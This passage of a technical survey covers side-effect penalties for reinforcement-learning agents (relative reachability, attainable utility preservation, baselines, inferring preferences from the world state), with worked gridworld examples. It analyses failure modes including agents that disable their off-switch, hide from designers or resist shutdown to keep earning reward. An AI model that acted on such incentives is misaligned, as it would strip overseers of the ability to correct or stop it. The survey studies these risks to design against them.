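In its simplest form, the penalty measures how hard it would be for the agent to return to a baseline state. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues showed that this is too crude, because the penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible step. Breaking a hundred vases is then penalized no more than breaking one. They tested the penalty in a small world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box to the right, where it stays movable, or take a shorter route by pushing it into a corner, where it is stuck for good. The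 agent can't fully undo either push, because pushing the box back from the right leaves the agent on a different side of it from where it started. Both pushes therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter route, pushing the box into the corner.

### Relative reachability

Their remedy, relative reachability, considers every state the agent might want to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

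Reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all policies. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is simply the chance of getting there at all. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline b:

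d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(0, Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x))

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. A gain in one state can't make up for a loss in another.

A tiny gridworld is enough to work this out by hand. A robot has to get from the left square to the right one, and two passages join them. A vase stands in the first, and the robot breaks it by walking through. A sliding gate blocks the second, and the robot can open or close it from either side. Crossing and moving the gate each take one step. The robot can be on the left or right, the gate open or closed, and the vase whole or broken, which makes eight states. The table gives the reachability of each state after the robot's first action, with γ = 0.9.

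| State to reach | After doing nothing | After opening the gate | After walking through the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, gate closed, vase whole | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Left, gate open, vase whole | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, gate open, vase whole | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, gate closed, vase whole | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Right, gate closed, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Left, gate closed, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
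| Right, gate open, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Left, gate open, vase broken | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Doing nothing is the baseline. Opening the gate makes three states harder to reach, by 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, so the penalty is 0.271/8, or about 0.034. Walking through the vase reduces reachability by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439, for a penalty of 3.439/8, or about 0.43. After opening the gate, the robot still has to cross, which adds a penalty of 0.045 compared with waiting at the open gate. The careful route's total penalty is therefore 0.079, less than a fifth of the penalty for walking through the vase. With γ = 1, the careful route has no penalty, and walking through the vase has a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5.

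### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. They assume that designers will sometimes get the reward wrong and correct it later, so the agent should remain able to pursue whatever the right goal turns out to be. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the method, called attainable utility preservation, uses these formulas:

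Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the robot in the same room has two auxiliary goals. One gives a point for every step in which the vase is whole, and the other gives a point for every step in which the gate is open. With γ = 0.9, a point at every step from now on adds up to 10 after discounting.

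| First action | Vase goal | Gate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 |
| Open the gate | 10 | 9 |
| Walk through the vase | 1 | 8.1 |

The gate goal is worth 9 if the robot opens the gate now, and 8.1 if it does something else first and opens the gate one step later. The scale is 10 + 8.1 = 18.1. The penalty is 9/18.1, or about 0.50, for walking through the vase and 0.9/18.1, or about 0.05, for opening the gate. Crossing through the open gate changes neither goal's value, so it has no penalty.

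The designer in this example thought of the vase, whereas Turner and colleagues used reward functions that give every state a random reward. For about half of these functions, the state with the highest reward has an intact vase, so breaking the vase would make that state unreachable. In their test worlds, five random functions were enough.

The robot is penalised for opening the gate even though this makes the gate goal easier. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in the ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, to discourage an agent from hiding from designers who want to switch it off. An agent that hides keeps its ability to pursue every goal, which is only a gain compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Like any penalty on all change, this one also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a free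 way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its task, which the penalty would discourage it from using.

Both penalties add up changes in value over many sources, which are states for relative reachability and goals for attainable utility. The loss-by-object term from the first section has the same form, with objects as the sources and the structure measure M as their value. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the penalty should add up.

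### Which complex things these penalties protect

These penalties give complex things some protection because such things are hard to replace. If an agent burns a unique book, every state that contains the book becomes difficult or impossible to reach. Complex things also tend to be useful for many purposes. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory machine that makes several kinds of widgets, where damaging the machine interferes with every goal that involves any of those widgets.

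But reachability is almost the same for things that are hard to rebuild and things that are far harder to rebuild. With γ = 0.99, a state 1,000 steps away has a reachability of about 0.00004, so destroying something that takes 1,000 steps to rebuild is penalized almost as much as destroying something that takes a billion, though their logical depths could differ by a factor of a million. With γ = 1, an agent that could reprint the book in a thousand years would receive no penalty for burning it today.

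The penalties also depend on how the agent describes the world. If the vase in the passage were replaced by the last copy of a manuscript, or by a blank notebook, and the robot recorded the object only as whole or destroyed, the first table would stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, with weights learned from human feedback. A structure measure could also supply such weights, so the two approaches could be combined.

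Other complex things get no protection, because losing them removes no option that the agent represents. A robot that records shelves only as full or empty can swap every book for a blank one without making any recorded state harder to reach. A short list of auxiliary goals leaves similar gaps. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using those three goals to make it careful in a more ambitious job. Such an agent could dig up a fossil bed under the factory without affecting any of the three. A structure measure would also need a detailed record of the fossils, but it wouldn't need a goal that involves them.

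The options being preserved are also only the agent's, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out about attainable utility. Suppose a robot locks a reading room and keeps the only key. It can still reach every state in which the room is open, with an extra step or two, but the readers can't get in. A structure measure would not detect this loss either, because the books are intact.

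### What to compare the world with

A penalty for lost options or lost structure has to measure the loss against a baseline state, and researchers have tried three baselines.

In a simulated sushi restaurant designed by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it, while the agent has to walk to a goal square elsewhere. If the starting state is the baseline against which losses are measured, the eaten dish counts as a loss, so the agent takes it off the belt on its way, which they call interference. A structure term with the same baseline would have the same problem. For example, a robot in a workshop would lose reward when a carpenter cut up an old chair for firewood, giving it a reason to stop the carpenter.

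The **inaction baseline** is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent may now undo its own good results, which is called offsetting. In another test world, a belt carries a vase towards the edge, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Since the vase breaks in the inaction world, the agent rescues it, collects the points and puts it back on the belt. This happens even with relative reachability, which counts only losses, because states with a broken vase are a few steps further away while the vase is whole. The penalty is small, but it applies at every step until the vase breaks. With γ = 1 the penalty disappears, since the agent could still break the vase at any time.

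Turner and colleagues use a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, from the agent's current state. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, and returning it to the belt doesn't reduce that penalty.

This third baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be with an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal gives it one point for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas it would be about 250 if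 the comparison were with being switched off.

Their solution is for the agent to predict what happens if it takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and to compare this with doing nothing throughout. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent using these simulations, called inaction rollouts, can't plan its landing when it jumps, because the rollout simulates it doing nothing after take-off.

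*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that rollouts don't fix. An agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so closing the door brings no reward. The plain inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to close it. A structure term with a stepwise baseline has the same flaw, so it gives an agent no reason to repair something it broke earlier.

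A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, just as the robot drops its heavy box when it stops. With a stepwise baseline, an agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that the plain inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

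Turner and colleagues compared the baselines in five small gridworlds. All the agents in the table except the ordinary agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world.

| Agent | Keeps a crate movable | Avoids bumping a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Keeps a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
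| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the stepwise version that penalised any change passed all five tests. This is weak evidence for measuring the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states, because Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass too if it uses the same baseline and penalises gains as well as losses. The results are better evidence that the baseline and the penalty on gains matter. None of the five tests includes a door that the agent should close behind it.

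Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither inaction baseline works in general, because some offsetting is good. An agent should close a door it opened only as a means to its task, but it shouldn't put the rescued vase back on the belt, since saving the vase was the point. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend the plain inaction baseline. Designers could then prevent bad offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to keep the vase off the belt may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Some tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues propose a baseline that protects the effects of completing the task and lets the agent undo the rest. The designer needs a causal model of the task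 to use this baseline, and Lindner and colleagues know how to apply it only to tasks with a definite goal.

### How strong to make the penalty

Suppose that getting across the room with the gate is worth 1 point, every step costs 0.1, and the penalty has weight λ. With the relative-reachability penalties from above, the robot's choices are worth:

- **Gate:** 0.8 − 0.079λ
- **Vase:** 0.9 − 0.43λ
- **Staying put:** 0

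The robot uses the gate if λ is between about 0.29 and 10. It breaks the vase if λ is lower and never moves if λ is higher.

The range of λ that works can be much narrower. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, agents never finished their task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal worth zero. The penalty then equalled the scale it was divided by, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

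Lindner and colleagues warn that in a chaotic environment, where small disturbances grow into large differences, there may be no value of λ that works. If a robot's every movement changes next month's weather, each one takes the world far from the baseline. Suppose this adds 0.3 to the penalty for each crossing and each movement of the gate. The gate route takes two steps and is now worth 0.8 − 0.679λ, while the vase route takes one and is worth 0.9 − 0.73λ. The robot then never chooses the gate, because it breaks the vase for any λ below about 1.2 and stays put for any higher value.

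Better predictions make this worse, because an agent that foresees more consequences of moving is penalized for more of them. A coarser description of the world helps only partly, because even a coarse description includes next month's weather. Lindner and colleagues prefer Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single futures. A robot's step may decide whether it rains on a certain day, but if the chance of rain is 30% whether or not the robot moves, the penalty is zero. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version.

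A measure of total structure might be less affected by chaos, because one arrangement of clouds probably has about as much structure as another. Counting structure object by object would bring the problem back, since every cloud that failed to form would count as a loss.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the attainable-utility penalty but adjust λ while the agent runs, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after harmless ones. This limits how often harm occurs in the long run but does little to protect a unique object, because λ rises only after the agent has destroyed it.

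### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives a similar penalty from a simpler idea. Side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that breaks the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for how well it could do on a random future task:

extra reward = β · D · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

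F(i) is the probability of task i, and β is the importance of future tasks. Each task consists of reaching one particular state, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to reach that state from s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, as if the task could end at any step with probability 1 − γ.

On its own, this reward leads to interference, because an agent in the sushi restaurant does better on future tasks involving the dish if nobody eats it. Krakovna and colleagues work out when this happens in a two-state world. Left alone, the world moves from the first state to the second and can't go back, but the agent can prevent the move. It has an incentive to do so when F(first) > (1 − γ) · F(second). With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless future tasks are at least 100 times as likely to need the second state as the first.

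Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible can give it a reason to stop somebody from eating sushi that a later task might need. An imaginary second agent, which starts from the state the world would be in if the real agent had done nothing, removes that reason. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs m, the reward is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. When somebody has eaten the sushi in the imaginary agent's world, tasks that need the sushi earn no reward, so the real agent has no reason to save it.

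In a deterministic world, one without chance events, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. The relative-reachability penalty for one state is

max(0, γᵐ − γⁿ) = γᵐ − min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

The agent can't change γᵐ, so it minimises the penalty by maximising the reward. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in worlds without chance events, the agent can't increase its extra reward by departing from the default, so it has no reason to interfere.

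The tests used the sushi restaurant and rooms with vases or boxes. In the hardest room, the agent had to collect three coins without pushing three boxes into places from which it couldn't retrieve them. An agent whose extra reward depended only on being able to return to its starting state got all three boxes stuck. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent lost that reward when it took the first one and then had no incentive to keep the boxes retrievable. Calculating the value of future tasks exactly prevented all side effects and interference in the smaller worlds, but required too much memory for this room. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the same values got about one box in three stuck, and broke the vase in 12% of episodes in the vase room.

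*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a robot that moves blocks. An ordinary planner clears a block out of the way by putting it on the blue area, and has to move it again when the next task needs that area. A planner that estimates the effort future tasks will take puts the block somewhere harmless, even though this takes a little more effort at first. It needs no separate penalty for side effects, but it avoids only those that would add to its own later work.

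### A goal that the agent learns later

In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues asked what problem these penalties solve. They describe a game between a person who knows the true reward and an agent that has to act before learning it. At some point the person reveals the reward, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible.

If the person reveals the reward with the same probability p at each step, the agent's best policy before then is to maximise

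(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. E averages over the rewards the person might have in mind, and V_R(s) is the most the agent could collect from state s if it knew that R was the true reward.

Suppose the person is equally likely to want the vase whole or broken, and gives the agent a point for every step the vase is in the state they want. Until the agent learns which they want, both states give the same average reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent with a whole vase can then collect 10 points if the person wants it whole, or break it and collect 9 if they want it broken, for an average of 9.5. An agent with a broken vase can't restore it, so it collects either 10 points or none, for an average of 5. The agent should therefore leave the vase alone, even though it has no reason to think that whole vases are better.

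Turner and colleagues show that the same formula can be rewritten as an impact penalty with the inaction baseline. The penalty's weight, λ, is p/(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of learning the true reward at each step. If that chance is 10%, λ should be about 0.11, and if it is 50%, λ should be 1. This penalty differs from the one in attainable utility preservation because it gives the agent extra reward for gains in ability. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent which maximises its own future ability may prevent people from correcting it. Their game excludes this risk because they assume that the person can always reveal the reward and that the agent then follows it.

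Turner and colleagues also tested attainable utility preservation in two gridworlds, where they revealed the true reward after ten steps. In the world with the crate, it did better than an ordinary agent for 780 of 1,000 random true rewards. In the world with a pacing person, it did better for only 493, and they don't know why. They haven't derived any existing penalty as a solution to the game. They call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

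### An options term in a proposal for corrigible agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts attainable utility to agents that can't see the whole state of the world. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent has five separate rewards, with weights that put them in order of priority. It should defer to people, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last of all, do its task. The fourth reward subtracts

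(1/k) · Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here b is the agent's belief about the state of the world before an action, b′ is its belief afterwards, and each of the k functions uᵢ scores states from 0 to 1. Suppose one function scores 1 if a vase is whole and another scores 1 if the off-switch works. If the agent pushes a crate and then thinks there is a 30% chance that it has broken the vase behind the crate, the penalty is (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15.

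These functions score states directly, so the term measures lost options only if the designer writes options into them, as Nayebi does for the off-switch. The designer could equally use a structure measure scaled from 0 to 1. The one-round version also assumes that the world stays exactly as it is when the agent does nothing, so in a world that changes by itself, the term would again penalize the agent for the eaten sushi.

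Nayebi proves that in a game with one round, the best policy is to wait for a person's approval, keep the switch working, say only true things and incur no penalty from the fourth term. Because the agent's first move is always to wait, the proof shows little about which side effects the agent would avoid when it acts.

A second theorem covers several rounds and learned approximations of the five rewards. It limits the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, but its conditions are very restrictive. One of them requires a safety margin to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible reward. The margin can't exceed the weight of the fourth term, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. When γ is 1/9, a reward two steps away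 counts for about 1% of its value. The theorem therefore covers only agents that barely plan ahead, although many side effects take longer than two steps to appear.

Nayebi considers the fourth term workable for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data. Work is ongoing to extend the term to robots and to programs that write code, which have far more possible actions.

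## The case for reading existing structure as evidence of human preferences

An agent that preserves options avoids breaking a vase in case somebody turns out to want it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the agent can often tell in advance that somebody does. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is still whole, people must have been walking round it, which suggests that they care about it.

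This would also explain why doing nothing seems a safe default. People have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so most changes make it worse. An impact penalty uses that fact crudely, because it also discourages the changes people want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and might buy a cup instead of making one, because making coffee would affect the water and the coffee maker.

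### Working back from a state to a reward

The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a person's reward function from what the person does. Usually the evidence is a record of the person's actions. Here the robot sees only the state s₀ in which it starts work, and assumes that a person called Alice has been acting there for the last T steps. Her reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the number of broken vases:

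r(s) = θ · f(s)

The robot has to estimate the weights θ. It assumes that Alice takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect after that action. She therefore chooses almost at random between actions of similar value, but rarely takes a much worse one. This gives every possible history a probability, and the probability of the observed state is a sum over all the histories that end in it:

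p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

The robot looks for the θ that makes this sum largest, with a prior that favours small weights.

Suppose Alice has crossed a room twice. Each time, she could walk straight through a vase or pass it on the left or right, and the extra effort of going around it lowers her score by 1 point. The robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses: a broken vase lowers Alice's score by 3 points, leaves it unchanged, or raises it by 3 points. To keep the arithmetic short, assume she thinks about one crossing at a time.

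If she doesn't care whether the vase breaks, walking through it has a weight of exp(0) = 1, and each of the two ways around it has a weight of exp(−1), or about 0.37. The chance that she goes around is then 0.74/1.74, or 42%. If she loses 3 points for breaking the vase, the weight of walking through it falls to exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the chance that she goes around rises to 94%. Four histories leave the vase whole: she goes left twice, right twice, or once each way in either order. The table adds them up.

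| Alice's view of a broken vase | Chance she goes round once | Chance the vase survives two crossings | Robot's estimate after seeing it whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs her 3 points | 94% | 88% | 83% |
| Means nothing to her | 42% | 18% | 17% |
| Gains her 3 points | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After five crossings, the first estimate would reach 98%.

The carpet just inside the door has a mark on it. Every route starts there and Alice can't clean the carpet, so the mark would be there whether she likes it, hates it or doesn't care. Each possibility therefore keeps its probability of one third. If she could easily have cleaned the carpet, the mark would be evidence that she doesn't mind it much. The robot's inference depends on its assumptions about what Alice could have done.

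With many features, the robot can't list every possible θ, so Shah and colleagues' algorithm improves an initial guess step by step. For each history that could have led to s₀, it computes the change to the weights that would make that history more likely. It then averages these changes, giving more influence to likelier histories. In a deterministic world, the change for one history is its feature totals minus the totals expected under the current weights from the same starting point. The algorithm requires a small world whose rules the robot knows, and a designer who supplies the features.

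### Tests in small worlds

The inferred reward usually ranks s₀ above every other state, so a robot that followed it alone would mostly stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore added it to a stated reward, which deliberately left something out:

final reward = inferred reward + λ · stated reward

They compared the result with a penalty on any change to the features and with relative reachability. They tuned λ for every method.

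| World | Stated reward alone | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | With inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands between the robot and a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A moving toy train breaks if the robot steps on it | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples need picking, but the stated reward is zero | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A train needs batteries, and the stated reward includes this | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
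| A train needs batteries, and the stated reward omits this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| The vase is far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The battery world best shows what inference adds. Alice started with two batteries, and the robot finds one battery left and the train still running. Both penalties discourage putting the last battery into the train, because that uses it up for good. The robot with the inferred reward does so anyway, because Alice did the same with the first battery. However, it also concludes that she dislikes spare batteries, since that would explain the missing one equally well. In a world with a rubbish bin, a robot with this belief might throw batteries away.

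In the apple world, the robot saw two apples in a basket and continued picking apples. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot might do a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

The method failed when the vase was far from Alice's route. She would almost never have gone near it, so its survival was almost no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. The example above gives the same result if the vase is so far away that Alice loses 6 extra points by reaching it. After one crossing, the estimated probability that she cares about the vase rises only from 33.3% to 33.6%.

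That failure occurred when the robot knew where Alice had started. When it treated every starting state as equally likely, it also considered histories in which her shortest path led through the vase, and it left the vase alone. In the room with the nearby vase, the robot still avoided the vase under the same uncertainty, but it inferred a smaller penalty for breakage because it considered many histories in which Alice had no chance to break anything.

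Adding the two rewards is only a rough solution, because Alice gives the robot a task when she wants something to change, while the inferred reward mostly favours leaving things as they are. Shah and colleagues also tried using the stated reward as the robot's first guess about Alice's preferences, which worked about as well. They suggest splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing herself, such as walking to a black door, and what she wanted to keep unchanged along the way. The second part would be very close to a preservation term. People with different tasks probably share most of it, so observing many people might help separate the two parts.

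### Simulating the past in larger environments

Adding up all possible histories is feasible only in very small worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample histories by running time backwards. One neural network guesses the person's last action from the present state, and another guesses the state before that action. Each update of the estimated reward then has three steps:

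1. Simulate backwards from s₀ for T steps.
2. From the state this reaches, simulate forwards as if the person were following the current estimate.
3. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the backward runs, and lower the weights of those that are more common in the forward runs.

Suppose the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken. She breaks it in the forward runs, but the backward runs contain a whole vase because they start with the vase whole. The update therefore raises the estimate of how much she values whole vases. Another network learns the features, so the designer doesn't have to supply them.

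With the original features, this version behaved like the exact method in the small worlds. Lindner and colleagues then tried it in a physics simulator. They trained a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged animal, to run, and gave their algorithm a single moment of its motion, including the speeds of its joints. For running forwards, an agent trained on the inferred reward scored 4,591, compared with 13,236 for the original agent. For running backwards, the scores were 5,730 and 13,361. A much cruder method, which rewards the agent for resembling the observed state, scored 6,466 forwards and 12,443 backwards. These scores are averages of only three runs, which varied a lot.

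The cruder method ignores history, so its success suggests that a single moment of running is enough to specify the behaviour. It did badly when the half-cheetah had to balance on its front leg. Judging from videos, the backward simulation reproduced that skill fairly well from one state, though the half-cheetah sometimes fell over.

None of the tests in the simulator checked whether an agent avoids side effects. Errors in the backward simulation also accumulate. Histories of up to 30 steps gave worse results than histories of 10, and a household robot might need to reconstruct months of people walking past a vase.

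### Effort instead of complexity

In the example with the two crossings, the vase could be replaced by a plain brick that Alice wants to keep upright, and the numbers would stay the same, because they depend on the effort she spent and not on the object's structure. Shah and Krasheninnikov contrast an intact vase with a dusty one. Keeping a vase intact takes effort, so few reward functions predict an intact vase unless they favour one. Dust gathers without effort, so most reward functions predict a dusty vase, and the dust is weak evidence of what Alice wants.

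An agent that protects structure and one that infers preferences make different decisions about ordinary things. A clean, bare floor in a house with a dog has very little structure, but somebody must keep cleaning it. A cobweb in the corner is intricate, but it is there because nobody has removed it. The first agent may keep the cobweb and tread mud across the floor, while the second has good evidence of what people want only for the floor. The two agree about a well-used library, where the books are complex and somebody keeps putting them back on the shelves.

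The argument that structures should be preserved because they are hard to rebuild also relies on past work, but it applies equally whether evolution or a librarian did that work. Work is evidence of a preference only if a person chose to do it and could have done something else.

### Where the evidence runs out

If nobody has ever visited a coral reef, it would be intact whatever people wanted, so its survival is no evidence that they value it. Shah and colleagues make the same point about oxygen. People want it in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the method would not infer the preference. They consider this a minor problem for household robots that could become important for more capable systems. A structure measure could still protect the reef if the agent's description of the world included it.

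Neglect is harder to interpret. As Lindner and colleagues note, a room may be messy because its owner, Bob, is too busy to clean it, so the mess doesn't show how clean he wants it. The same problem applies to things that are hard to remove. Suppose demolishing a derelict factory would lower its owner's reward by 5 points. An owner who doesn't care about the factory leaves it standing with a probability of 99.3%, and one who would gain 2 points from its absence does so with a probability of 95.3%. The factory's survival is therefore weak evidence of what its owner wants. An intact vase is more informative because breaking it would have saved Alice effort.

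Coercion can defeat the inference. If a guard fines Alice 3 points for breaking the vase, she behaves exactly as she would if she valued it at 3 points. A robot that doesn't know about the guard will conclude that she values the vase, and observing more crossings will not correct the mistake. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge a more general version of this problem. Their model attributes the whole state of an environment to one person, but many people shape a real environment and restrict what the others can do.

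The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, assuming too short a history left the robot unsure about her preferences, since one or two actions could serve many goals. Assuming too long a history did little harm to learning what to avoid, but made the robot worse at inferring tasks. If it assumed Alice had collected only two apples in 100 steps, for example, it would conclude that she didn't want apples very much.

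A long history can also make weak evidence look strong. In the example where Alice would lose 6 extra points by going to the vase, the robot would be 76% sure after 1,000 crossings that she cares about it, even though she may never have thought about it. The robot is this confident because it assumes that people sometimes make pointless detours at random. If Alice never does, the vase would have survived whether or not she wanted it, so the robot has learned nothing about her preference.

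### Counting what other agents can still do

A different approach to protecting people's interests is to estimate how well others will be able to pursue their goals after the agent has finished. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add this to the reward in the agent's last step:

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward and s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a possible value function for the others, giving the reward they can expect from s′, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ determine how much the agent's own reward and everyone else's count.

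This covers the case of the robot that locks a reading room and keeps the only key. Alamdari and colleagues tested a similar case in a small world where two agents each had to build a box in a factory with one key. In the version where both agents act at the same time, the first receives its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's reward.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
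|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key after using it | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so even a very small α₂ is enough to make the first agent return it. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which doesn't improve the total.

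This reward also rises when the agent helps others. Another version replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), so that making others worse off lowers the reward but making them better off doesn't raise it. In a test with a doll that several other agents want to play with, the agent using the first version moved the doll closer to most of them. With the second version, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one of them worse off. Like the loss-by-object term, the second version doesn't let one agent's gain cancel another's loss.

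The approach has a drawback that the two-agent test doesn't show. If the agent expects the others to do badly, it can avoid the final penalty by never finishing its task. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and the agent can always finish. They leave open where realistic value functions would come from and how to compare rewards that different agents measure on different scales.

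In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) have the robot imagine swapping places with another agent, so that they don't need to specify the other agent's value function. The robot judges the swapped position by its own experience, then combines that value with the value of its actual position. A selfishness setting controls the weighting, from 1, where the robot ignores the other agent, to 0, where it considers only the other agent.

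In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and each could harm the other in a collision. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which also removed the only danger to themselves. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. In another test, a robot and a human collected batteries, with each extra battery worth less than the one before. Their rewards were most equal when the robot's selfishness was 0.5.

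Judging others by one's own experience works only where their needs are similar. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot that gains reward by plugging itself into a wall socket shouldn't conclude that a cat would enjoy it too. Their robot also needed to know where the cat was even when the cat was out of sight, and it relied on a hand-written program to swap its place with the cat's.

According to Alamdari and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2020) rewarded an AI assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, or control over their surroundings. This method needs neither a goal nor a swap. In some cases it worked better than trying to infer the person's goal and helping with it.

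All these methods need somebody else in the environment whose interests the agent can represent. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that attainable utility preservation has no such requirement, so it can also restrain an agent that works alone. Alamdari and colleagues hope to include climate and waterways among the things an agent considers, but the agents in their experiments all have tasks or preferences of their own. To protect a reef that nobody uses, a designer would have to decide what counts as a good outcome for the reef.

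## Tests of side-effect penalties on Game of Life patterns

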